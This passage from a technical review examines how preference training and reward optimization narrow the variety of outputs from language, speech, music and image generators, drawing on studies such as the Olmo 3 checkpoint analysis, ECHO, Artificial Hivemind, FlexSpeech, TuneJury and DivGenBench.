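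$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several outputs are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them. Suppose the base model tells two equally funny jokes in a ratio of 60 to 40. Without typicality bias, the ratio would stay the same. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the more common joke's share rises to 94%.

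The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. They tested whether the response to which a base model assigned higher probability also got the higher helpfulness score. It did so more often than chance, and they estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that is more typical by one standard deviation would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. With all 28,283 pairs and an adjustment for correctness, the estimates fall to 0.46 and 0.49.

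The association in this dataset is solid, but the estimates of α can't be used directly in the exponent, because the theory uses the log-probability of a whole response and the fit used the average per token. If raters respond to the average, the exponent for a response of $T$ tokens is $1 + \alpha/(\beta T)$. At β = 0.1, that is about 1.29 for a joke of 20 tokens and 1.03 for a story of 200. The common joke's share would then rise from 60% to 63% instead of 94%. Even an exponent of 1.03 has some effect, because long texts can differ a lot in total log-probability. For two 200-token stories whose average log-probabilities differ by 0.1 per token, it changes the odds between them by a factor of 1.8, which is still much weaker than the collapse the original formula implies.

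Typical text may also be better in ways that the correctness score missed. Clumsy or incoherent sentences are improbable, and raters have good reason to mark them down. *A Probability--Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) describes a common finding that quality rises with probability only up to a point and then falls. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) reports that the best text is about as surprising as the model's random output is on average, and so is much less probable than the most probable text. If so, a straight line with slope α fits only part of the range, and raters might start to mark down a model's prose once it became predictable enough.

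Evidence from fiction supports this. In *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, Sui (2026) found that a reward model trained on experts' preferences gave higher quality scores to less predictable stories, though scores may be highest when unpredictability is high but not maximal. HelpSteer's raters were judging helpfulness, and it makes sense to want predictable answers to practical questions but less predictable stories.

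Zhang and colleagues' check on four more preference datasets mildly supports their theory. Across five base models, the preferred response was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the lowest of these figures could be due to chance. The check didn't control for correctness, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one dataset.

Independent tests are scarce. In one of the closest, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), small open models chose the better of two stories, and the analysis held length constant. For evenly matched stories, α = 0.57 would raise the more predictable one's chance of winning by about 14 percentage points for each unit of difference in log-likelihood per token. The increase was about 6 points for the OLMo-2 base model, while the Zephyr family's base model slightly favored less predictable stories. Preference training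 did not measurably increase either family's preference for predictable stories. The study used ten story prompts and no human raters, so it is weak evidence about people, but it gives no reason to expect the same bias in all raters and texts.

Raters probably favor familiar wording in some tasks, and Skobelev and colleagues note that collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove such a bias. It is much less clear that the bias is strong enough to cause collapse by itself. An ordinary 55% preference can cause collapse without it.

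### What the formula implies for timing

The following is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. It treats unsystematic scatter separately from habits such as late downbeats.

If raters slightly prefer exact timing, optimizing for their ratings should reduce timing variation, but perhaps not by much. For example, a generator's notes might deviate independently from the grid with a standard deviation of 18.5 ms, like those of the jazz pianist whom Datseris and colleagues recorded. If the reward falls in proportion to the average squared deviation, and listeners choose an exact take over a typical one 55% of the time, the optimum divides the variance by $1 + 2g/(N\beta)$, where $g$ is the reward gap between the two takes and $N$ is the number of notes. At β = 0.1, the standard deviation falls to 13.1 ms for a four-note phrase but only to 18.1 ms for a passage of 100 notes.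 The effect is smaller in the longer passage because the preference for the whole take is spread over more notes, and the reference model almost never plays 100 notes exactly on the grid by accident.

The outcome is very different if the generator has learned tight and loose playing as two styles, as it might if it learned from both quantized and unquantized recordings. Choosing a style is a single decision, so the two-style example applies, and 88% of takes would be tight if the styles started out equally common.

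A habit that raters like, such as playing downbeats slightly late to create swing, would survive but become more uniform across takes. Suppose a generator's soloists play their downbeats 20 ms late on average, with a standard deviation of 10 ms between takes. Raters like a 30 ms delay best and choose it over 20 ms in 55% of comparisons. The reward falls with the squared distance from 30 ms. Optimizing at β = 0.1 raises the average delay to 28 ms and reduces the standard deviation to 4.5 ms.

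Deviations that raters can't hear earn equal rewards, so the optimum leaves them as common as they were. This may apply to the direction of individual timing errors, since reversing them made no clear difference to swing for most of the tunes in the piano experiment. It may also apply to late downbeats if the raters are from the general public. A generator that had learned to play downbeats late from recordings could then continue to do so.

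## Language models: training experiments and texts in use

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is an early experiment on how RLHF changes the variety of a model's outputs. After RLHF, a model's summaries of the same text were more alike than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and so were its summaries of different texts. On the other task, following general instructions, RLHF made no meaningful difference to diversity.

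Another early study, *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, separated the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affect different kinds of variation. More recent work measures finished outputs after every training stage and finds that much of the loss of variety occurs before preference optimization begins.

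### Where Olmo 3 loses its variety

Ai2 publishes the intermediate versions of Olmo 3, so outsiders can test the model after each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 seven-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks, including summaries, arithmetic, programming, stories and questions about contested topics. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt, with 500 prompts for most tasks, and measured the average distance in meaning between outputs for the same prompt.

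Two of the model's lines, Think and Instruct, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Think writes out its reasoning before answering, while Instruct answers directly. The third line, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over the 15 tasks.

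| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The 4 points of diversity that Think lost to DPO look negligible partly because little diversity remained after supervised fine-tuning. DPO removed about 11% of what remained in Think and about 37% of what remained in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model already writes narrowly, the chosen and rejected responses are both close to its usual output, so DPO has little to change.

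### Why the supervised examples matter

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the example responses. If the examples come from only a few authors, the model learns to write like them. Think's 2.3 million examples came from two other language models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's 2.2 million came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

The strongest evidence that the examples matter is that supervised fine-tuning lowered diversity with one set of examples and raised it with another. Ai2 started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the version of Think that had already lost 62% of its diversity, rather than from the base model. Training on the broader examples then reduced the loss to 38%.

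The two datasets differ in other ways too, so comparing them isn't a clean test of how many sources a developer should use. For instance, Instruct's examples leave out the reasoning traces and include calls to software tools. But the format of the answer doesn't seem to explain the loss of diversity. When Karouzos and colleagues made Think answer without writing out its reasoning, its accuracy fell on the harder tasks, and on most tasks its diversity did not recover.

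Other researchers have blamed DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, got answers that all had the same meaning. The Olmo 3 results on TruthfulQA suggest how both accounts could be right. Instruct lost 8 points in supervised fine-tuning and 48 in DPO, which fits Liu's finding, whereas Think lost 66 points in supervised fine-tuning and 13 in DPO. Which stage removes the most variety depends on how much the earlier stages have left.

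Losses of variation from supervised fine-tuning also carry over into preference optimization, because the fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for DPO. If supervised fine-tuning has made a kind of story very rare, that kind stays rare unless the comparisons strongly favor it.

These results don't rule out an effect of preference optimization, even in the supervised stage. Some of Instruct's examples came from GPT models that OpenAI had trained with RLHF. If RLHF narrowed those models' writing, Instruct would have learned the narrower writing from its supervised data. Nobody can measure this from the Olmo 3 checkpoints, because the intermediate versions of the GPT models aren't public.

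### Reinforcement learning without preferences

RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's diversity although its training used no KL penalty. One likely reason is that every correct answer to an arithmetic problem earns the same reward, so the objective doesn't favor one over another. The models also stopped far short of the optimum, solving 50% to 61% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic questions, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

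So RL-Zero stayed varied partly because it learned less. Its rewards came from automatic checks, not judgements of taste, so we can't infer from its 93% how much diversity a model would keep after reinforcement learning on human preferences.

Some of the variety that Think and Instruct lost consisted of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the loss was real narrowing among correct answers. Their figures are 83% for instructions with checkable constraints, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one programming test and under 10% for another. (The averages in their own tables imply higher shares for most of these tasks. For Think on the first programming test, they give about 65%, so the estimates are rough.)

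### Stories that beat the base model's and resemble each other

Fiction has no answer key, and the base model's output was more varied there than on any other task. Its 16 stories for each prompt had an average Vendi score of 6.9, meaning they were about as varied as seven completely unrelated stories. Both trained models scored 2.6, but their stories won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model's.

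| Version | Effective number of stories | Comparisons won against the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.9 | |
| Instruct after supervised fine-tuning | 3.2 | 93.1% |
| Instruct after DPO | 2.8 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| Think after supervised fine-tuning | 2.9 | 96.8% |
| Think after DPO | 2.6 | 98.0% |
| Think, final | 2.6 | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six versions | 6.7–7.0 | 49–55% |

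GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, judged all of these comparisons. Karouzos and colleagues treat its judgements only as supplementary evidence because model judges have known limitations on creative work. Models also produced the preference data, through delta learning for Think and partly through GPT-4.1's judgements for Instruct. The experiment therefore can't show how training on human readers' preferences would change a model's stories, or whether human readers would prefer the results.

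GPT-4.1 mini may favor Instruct for sharing its own family's style, since GPT-4.1 supplied some of Instruct's supervised examples and judged some of its preference pairs. But this favoritism can't be the main explanation, because Think did just as well after learning from two models that aren't from OpenAI.

The base model is also easy to beat, because some of its stories may not follow the prompt or may not be stories at all. Those failures would raise its diversity score and lower its win rate, so the fall from 6.9 to 2.6 may overstate the loss of good stories. The experiment didn't include a comparison with 16 stories by different people, which would help.

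The judge also saw only two stories at a time, one from each model, so a model could have a high win rate however much its 16 stories repeated one another.

DPO accounts for little of the narrowing in fiction. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Instruct from 6.9 to 3.2 and Think from 6.9 to 2.9, and DPO then lowered them by another 0.3 or 0.4. Most of the improvement in win rate also came during supervised fine-tuning.

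### More varied words for fewer ideas

The stories became more alike in meaning but more varied in wording. On story prompts, Think's score for distinct word sequences (EAD) rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. For example, all 16 stories could be about a lighthouse keeper who finds an old letter and forgives his father, but be told in completely different sentences.

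Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring combination of lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. The repetition is easy to see in names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 language models write stories in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the same rate as if the model chose evenly among only 14 names.

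Repetition in the base model's stories may also explain part of the rise in distinct wording. The EAD score pools the word sequences from all 16 outputs, so repetition inside one story lowers it as much as repetition between stories. Base models often get stuck repeating themselves under conservative sampling settings, which Karouzos and colleagues used to match the other models. With the looser sampling recommended for the base model, its score on stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36. Part of the increase after training may therefore reflect greater within-work variation, with each story repeating itself less, even as between-output variation falls.

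In open-ended tasks, wording often becomes richer while meaning narrows, but this pattern is not universal. On GSM8K, the variety of Think's wording also fell, from 0.45 to 0.32.

On questions about contested topics, the average distance between Think's answers fell by 78%, but the answers still contradicted each other slightly more than they implied each other. This was no longer true of Instruct's answers. Think's answers might still express several points of view, or they might be inconsistent.

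### Almost perfect ranking and one repeated word

Developers often check preference training with ranking accuracy, the share of new comparisons in which the model gives the preferred response a higher score. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained models that could no longer write, even though their ranking accuracy was almost perfect.

Li and colleagues began with Llama-2-7B and 5,383 sets of four responses about driving, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. After training, the model put the best response first in 99.5% of 600 new sets. But 96% of its own outputs were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated the meaningless fragment "textt". Fourteen of the 17 base models they tested collapsed in a similar way, though some needed up to six times as much training.

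With two responses, the loss that they used is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}]\big)$$

where each score $s$ is the average log-probability per token of a response. Suppose the scores are −1 and −2. If training lowers both by 20, the difference is still 1 and the loss is exactly the same. The tokens of the better response now have a typical probability below one in a billion, and the loss doesn't control where the missing probability goes.

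Twelve of the 14 collapsed models mostly produced a single token. The other two mostly cycled through the forms of one word, "crash" or "collision". Li and colleagues found that training had shifted the model's final internal state in about the same direction at every position in the text, for both good and bad responses. When they added this shift to an unmodified copy of the base model, the copy also produced the single token on every new prompt. Random shifts of the same size did not have this effect.

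Ordinary DPO did not cause this collapse, and only 1% of its outputs were degenerate even after three times the usual training. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how large a gap between responses each method requires. The loss above averages log-probabilities over tokens and has almost no effect once $\beta$ times the gap reaches about 5, which requires a gap of 42 per token at their setting of $\beta = 0.12$. DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it needs a total gap of 50, or about 0.3 per token for a response of average length.

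SimPO, a published method between these two, did collapse when Li and colleagues updated all the model's weights and trained for three times the usual budget. Between 80% and 86% of its outputs were degenerate.

Anyone who read a few samples would notice a model that repeats "textt", so this failure is far easier to detect than a shortage of plots. It matters here because measuring how well a model fit preference data did not reveal it. Across 17 versions of Llama-2 trained on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-rated responses, the versions that ranked new responses most accurately tended to produce the worst text. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with how often a separate reward model scored a version's text above the base model's. These runs deliberately included settings that cause collapse, so the correlation would probably be weaker among models that developers consider fit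 for release.

### Different models, the same river

Switching models gives a user new ideas only if the models' answers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues argued that the answers are often similar. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

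Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the evidence is weaker than this example suggests. They repeated the test with 15 newer models and reanalysed answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 models. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of those earlier answers, so they did not contain the second cluster.

When language models were asked for a metaphor about time, rivers appeared in 90.2% of the earlier answers and 80.5% of the new ones. Some of the new answers listed several metaphors. Among those that gave only one, the effective number of comparisons was 1.86. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated but dispute the description of two clusters, because they found one dominant comparison and many rare ones. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so it is a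 poor guide to how models answer other requests.

They also make a broader criticism of how Jiang and colleagues measured similarity. The original study counted two answers as convergent if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8, and compared this with a typical similarity of 0.11 for answers to unrelated prompts. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic and often a format, so their similarity will be well above 0.11 even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas still passed the 0.8 threshold. The pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so this problem doesn't explain all of the convergence.

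Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, and plenty of people would also choose a cliché like "Time is a river." Even proof that the models converge would not show that preference optimization is the cause, because the models are trained on overlapping text and some are trained directly on the outputs of others.

Jiang and colleagues also collected ratings of the same responses from many people and compared them with the scores of reward models and model judges. The scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about a response or when the responses were of similar quality. Small errors can easily change the order of responses whose average ratings are close, which partly explains the result. But these are also the cases in which the choice comes down to taste, and a reward model that misjudges them can push a generator trained on its scores towards a style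 that no group of readers particularly wants.

### Texts that people polish with a model

Outside the laboratory, much of what models write reaches readers through people who asked the models for help. Sourati and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) studied both this help and its possible effects on published writing.

For their controlled test, they took 1,000 stories from Reddit and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all from before ChatGPT's release. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish each text with neutral prompts, such as a request to rephrase it. The variance of writing complexity across texts fell by 21% to 50% in most cases. But it rose by about 23% when they asked Llama 3 to correct the syntax and grammar of the abstracts.

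The meaning of the texts hardly changed, and 87% of the similarities between their embeddings before and after were above 0.95. This is the reverse of what happened to Olmo 3's stories, where wording diversified and meaning converged. The difference makes sense because the human authors had already supplied the content, and the models could change only the style.

Readers use stylistic variation to form an impression of who is writing, and the polished texts preserved less of that variation. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict facts about authors from their writing. For age group, the classifiers' F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.351 to 0.260 after a model rewrote the texts, compared with 0.244 for random guessing. Scores for gender, personality, political affiliation and other traits fell less and stayed well above chance. On the rewritten texts, the classifiers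 also tended to predict that authors were older and more often Democratic than they were. Someone who wants privacy might welcome losing these cues, but a quality rating for a single text wouldn't measure the change.

Sourati and colleagues found that variance in published texts fell after ChatGPT's release in all three of their sources, which together supplied more than 775,000 stories, news articles and abstracts. Variance in abstracts was already declining, and the decline became nearly three times as steep. Months with more AI-written text, as identified by a detection program, predicted later falls in variance for stories and abstracts but not for local news. These results are consistent with models making writing more uniform, but changes in who was publishing and why could also explain them.

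People who rely on a model seem to notice some of what they lose. In a randomized trial that *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports, participants who used a model heavily considered their essays less creative and much less in their own voice. Their essays also formed a tight cluster in meaning, whereas those by people without a model were spread widely. Yet the heavy users did not report being significantly less satisfied with the result. A developer who asked only about satisfaction would have missed a loss that the same writers reported when someone asked about their voice. (With about 70 people in the comparison, a modest drop in satisfaction could have gone undetected, and people who chose to use the model heavily may have cared less about the essay in the first place.)

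### Better stories, but more alike

In the best-known experiment on borrowed ideas, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some short-story writers plot ideas from a language model. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), the ideas raised the creativity ratings of individual stories but made different writers' stories more similar.

Each writer gains by accepting the suggestion, and the loss of variety affects only people who read many of the stories. People who rate one story at a time can't see that loss, and neither can raters in preference training.

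Later studies mostly confirm that AI assistance makes people's work more alike, but they disagree about how much. The 2025 review *Generative AI and Creativity* estimated that working with AI lowers the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, the average AI-assisted result would be less diverse than about 80% of unassisted ones. But the estimate comes from only six observations, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant effect. This larger analysis is probably the better guide to the average. The effect also appears in natural comparisons outside the laboratory, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*.

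None of this shows that preference optimization is the cause. The studies compared writers who used a finished product with writers who did not, and those products had been through pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. People who see the same example often develop similar ideas, whatever its source. Psychologists call this effect fixation, and de Rooij and Biskjaer consider it a close parallel. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025), a follow-up to Doshi and Hauser's experiment, gave writers plots from ten different AI personas, and their stories were as varied as those of people working alone. The similarity in the original experiment may have come largely from giving everyone ideas from one uniform source.

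A better test would give writers the same model before and after preference training. Padmakumar and He (2024) came close when they had people write essays with GPT-3, a base model, or InstructGPT, its successor trained with human feedback. Essays became less diverse with InstructGPT but not with GPT-3. This is the most direct evidence that training after the base model affects the variety in people's writing. But InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning, the stage that removed most of the variety from Olmo 3's stories, so the experiment can't show whether fine-tuning or preference training was responsible.

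## Speech, music and image generators: what training on ratings does to variation

The best evidence that human ratings can protect variation comes from speech. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) trained a Korean text-to-speech model in two ways. Rewarding accurate transcription made the voice nearly monotone. Training on a few hundred human comparisons instead produced speech that listeners found far more natural than the monotone voice. In most experiments with music and images, a reward model fitted to earlier ratings scores the outputs, which often become more alike.

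### Fewer errors in a flatter voice

Prosody is the melody and rhythm of speech, including changes in pitch, pauses and emphasis. The starting model was trained on 36,000 hours of Korean speech and then on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls.

Shin and colleagues first used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was

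$$R = \frac{1}{0.6/U_c + 0.4/U_\ell}$$

where $U_c$ falls as a speech recognizer makes more errors in transcribing the output, and $U_\ell$ rises with a measure of the output's likelihood. Both lie between 0 and 1. Nothing in this formula rewards lively pitch, and a flat delivery may be easier to transcribe.

The other method, DPO, ran for three rounds. In each round, people made 200 new comparisons between outputs of the current model, which also served as the reference model. GRPO used 1.6 million text prompts.

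Twenty-seven people then cast 596 votes on which of two anonymous recordings had more natural pitch and flow. The votes gave each system an Elo score, based on a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which a 400-point lead usually means winning about 91% of comparisons.

| System | Character errors | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, round 2 | 3.6% | 1190 |
| Starting model | 2.9% | 1150 |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.8% | 1097 |
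| DPO, round 3 | 3.3% | 1064 |
| Supertone (commercial) | 3.0% | 1047 |
| ElevenLabs (commercial) | 4.7% | 955 |
| GRPO, with a reward for matching the speaker's voice | 42.6% | 879 |
| GPT-4o mini TTS (commercial) | 2.9% | 849 |
| GRPO | 2.2% | 754 |

GRPO produced the fewest errors and the least natural speech. Its score implies that listeners would choose the starting model over it about 91% of the time. Adding a reward for matching the speaker's voice didn't solve the problem, because some utterances then failed to end.

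The case for DPO is weaker than Shin and colleagues suggest. They write that DPO "restores" prosodic variation, but it seems to have begun from the starting model, not the monotone one, so it would have avoided the damage rather than repaired it. Only round 2 scored above the starting model. Its 40-point lead corresponds to winning 56% of comparisons, which is well within the margin of error with about 130 votes per system. The score then fell by 126 points in round 3. Shin and colleagues suggest that the model learned less from later comparisons, which would explain a plateau but not a fall.

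They also didn't measure whether DPO made the speech more varied. They plotted the distribution of pitch only for the starting model and the GRPO model, and it was narrower after GRPO. They reported no measure of variation in duration for any model. The evidence that the DPO voices kept their prosody is that listeners judging pitch and flow preferred them.

Even so, a 91% preference is far stronger than any found in the experiments on quantized music. Prosody marks where a phrase ends and which word matters, so most of it is systematic variation, like Plaunt's shaping of the Chopin nocturne. Ordinary listeners notice when it is missing, and a model can learn from their comparisons to keep it.

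### Preference training applied only to timing

In *FlexSpeech*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing timing alone. One part of their system predicts how long each speech sound lasts, and another produces the audio. They applied DPO only to the first part, because after supervised fine-tuning it still produced unnatural pauses and "overly mechanical duration patterns".

Annotators listened once to each of two versions and picked the better one, judging about 60 pairs an hour. Fifty pairs, less than an hour's work for one person, improved the system about as much as 1,000 did.

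With DPO, the system's word error rate fell from 2.9% to 1.9% in English and from 2.5% to 1.2% in Chinese. Listeners' ratings of how well the speech matched the target speaker's voice and prosody rose by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The paper doesn't report how much durations varied with and without DPO. Since word errors fell so sharply, part of the improvement probably came from removing faults such as misplaced pauses, and the durations may have become more appropriate without becoming more varied.

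Listeners also rated real recordings about 0.2 points less natural than FlexSpeech's output, on a scale from −3 to 3. This resembles the preference for quantized music, but sound quality could explain it. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) scored human recordings with NISQA, a program that predicts listeners' quality ratings. The originals averaged 4.07, and the same recordings averaged 4.35 after the researchers passed them through a speech generator's encoding. Re-encoding can't improve a speaker's delivery much, so the score probably rose because the audio was cleaner. FlexSpeech's listeners may also have been responding to cleaner audio.

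Vu and colleagues also trained a speech model by DPO with human recordings as the preferred examples. Its word error rate rose from 3.9% to 4.6% at β = 0.1, and to 29.8% at β = 0.01. Choosing human speech as the winner of every comparison is therefore no guarantee that a model will speak better. (They used only automatic measures and didn't test prosodic variation.)

### Reward models for music

Music developers were already using preference training on a large scale in 2024. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes MusicRL, a system from that year that learned from about 300,000 comparisons by users. One version was trained to improve audio quality and fit to the text prompt, and another to score well on a reward model fitted to the comparisons. Listeners preferred a version that combined both goals. The developers kept the comparisons private,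 so later researchers built open reward models from other data.

In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score audio on about 17,500 pairs of clips. Existing audio and text models convert a clip and its prompt into 2,048 numbers, and a small network turns those into a single score. The researchers fitted the scores to people's choices with the Bradley–Terry model. On new pairs, people had chosen the higher-scoring clip 71% of the time.

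Kim and colleagues acknowledge that TuneJury loses variation within long pieces because one of the two audio models averages its description of the clip over time. A song that builds to a climax and one that stays at the same level could end up with similar averages.

TuneJury also undervalues human music. In a set of clips from four generators and one collection of real recordings, listeners rated the real music highest, but TuneJury ranked it third. Optimizing a generator for this reward model's scores therefore wouldn't push it towards whatever listeners preferred in the real recordings. Kim and colleagues attribute the low ranking partly to a shortage of real music in the training data. Even in that data, crowdworkers chose real music over generated music only about 59% of the time.

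The source of the labels matters too. In *CMI-RewardBench*, Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) first trained a music reward model on 110,000 pairs judged by an AI model, Qwen3-Omni. On musical quality, the reward model matched 70.8% of human experts' choices. Further training on human judgements raised this to 78.2% and made the reward model agree less often with Qwen3-Omni. A generator optimized on the AI judgements alone would therefore learn to satisfy somewhat different preferences from the experts'.

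### What happens when a generator pursues the score

The gentlest way to use a reward model is to generate several clips and keep the one with the highest score. With $N$ candidates, this makes no clip more than $N$ times as likely as before, whereas preference training with a small β can multiply the odds by millions. Kim and colleagues found that, for two generators, the selected clips became more varied as the number of candidates increased. Ma and colleagues found that selecting from up to ten candidates improved the generated clips, but listeners still preferred real music.

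Kim and colleagues also optimized for the score more directly. For two generators, TangoFlux and SAO-small, they adjusted the random noise each clip starts from, without changing the generators. They also generated 900 clips and fine-tuned a third generator, FluxAudio-S, on the 90 with the highest scores.

They then measured how far the outputs were from a reference set of 706 music tracks. The measure sorts clips into clusters of similar sound and compares the share of each set's clips that falls in each cluster. Lower values mean the outputs are closer to the reference music.

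| Generator | TuneJury score, before and after | Distance from reference music, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux, adjusted noise | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 |
| SAO-small, adjusted noise | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 |
| FluxAudio-S, lowest learning rate | −0.26 → −0.10 | 1.76 → 2.05 |
| FluxAudio-S, highest learning rate | −0.26 → 0.15 | 1.76 → 2.43 |

TangoFlux moved closer to the reference music and the other two moved away, probably because of where they started. TangoFlux had a low score and was far from the reference, so raising its score also corrected faults that set it apart from real music. SAO-small was already close, and the remaining ways to raise its score moved it away from the reference. TangoFlux still ended up farther from the reference than SAO-small.

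The distance from the reference set rises if a generator makes the same clip every time, but also if it makes many different clips in a style that the set lacks. A rise therefore doesn't show that the clips became less varied. People didn't rate the optimized clips, so the gains are only in TuneJury's predictions. When Kim and colleagues repeated the retraining for several rounds at the lowest learning rate, the predicted score fell below its starting value by the third round.

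*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) provides better evidence about variety. The researchers used GRPO to train a piano generator to score well on Audiobox Aesthetics, a Meta model that predicts aesthetic ratings of audio. Average ratings rose in a test with 14 listeners. But *SMART* also reports that optimizing too far "dramatically reduces diversity of model outputs". The abstract gives no figure for this loss, so it isn't clear how much variety a developer would lose by stopping where listeners' ratings were highest.

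### The missing measurement of microtiming

The most direct test of whether preference training removes valued variation in music would be to measure microtiming deviations in a generator's output before and after training. Neither *TuneJury* nor *CMI-RewardBench* reports such a measurement. The abstract of *SMART* mentions changes in several low-level features but does not specify whether timing was one of them.

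A piano generator like the one Jonason and colleagues used would suit the test well. Its output is MIDI, a format that records when each note starts, so researchers wouldn't have to estimate timing from audio. They could take a few hundred pieces from before and after training and compare the spread of the timing deviations, the correlation between neighbouring deviations and the average delay on downbeats. The spread would show whether scatter had disappeared, and the average delay would show whether the habit of playing downbeats late had survived.

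A simpler experiment, with no generator, would use a reward model to score the original, quantized and exaggerated versions that Datseris and colleagues made of the same piano solos. If the original and quantized versions got the same score, optimizing for that score wouldn't push a generator to change its timing. If the quantized versions scored higher, it would be worth checking whether the reward model had learned this from listeners or from the clean sound of computer-made music.

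### Images in the same glossy style

Image researchers have measured the loss of variety in more detail. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call it preference mode collapse when an image generator narrows to a small range of high-scoring outputs. They trained FLUX, an open image generator, to score well on HPS-v2.1, a reward model fitted to people's choices between images.

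Their test, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, divided equally among four kinds of variety:

- For faces, prompts specify age, ethnicity and features, and the measure is the average similarity between the faces in different images.
- For style, prompts name one of 27 kinds of art, and the measure is how much of the range of real paintings the images cover.
- For layout, the generator makes several images from the same prompt, and the measure is how much the positions of objects differ.
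- For tone, prompts ask for particular lighting or colours, and the measure adds up the spread in saturation, brightness and contrast across images.

The table compares FLUX before training with four training methods. Higher numbers mean more variety, except for faces.

| | Style | Tone | Layout | Similarity of faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.179 | 0.408 | 0.563 | 0.280 |
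| D²-Align | 0.253 | 0.412 | 0.636 | 0.251 |
| SRPO | 0.234 | 0.352 | 0.580 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.130 | 0.259 | 0.488 | 0.348 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.044 | 0.168 | 0.389 | 0.391 |

Flow-GRPO cut the coverage of styles by about three-quarters and the variety in tone by almost 60%. Its HPS-v2.1 score rose from 0.310 to 0.367, the highest of any method. Other automatic measures gave mixed results. One predictor of aesthetic ratings fell from 6.4 to 5.9, while two other quality scores rose slightly.

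Much of this loss is a failure to follow instructions. A generator that answers requests for Cubism and Rococo with the same glossy picture covers few styles because it ignores the prompt. Only the layout measure compares images made from identical prompts, and by that measure the loss under Flow-GRPO was smaller, at 31%.

Results with a second reward support this reading. When Chen and colleagues added a score for how well the image matched the prompt, Flow-GRPO's coverage of styles rose from 0.044 to 0.133, and its faces became about as varied as those of untrained FLUX. Variety in style, layout and tone remained below the starting level.

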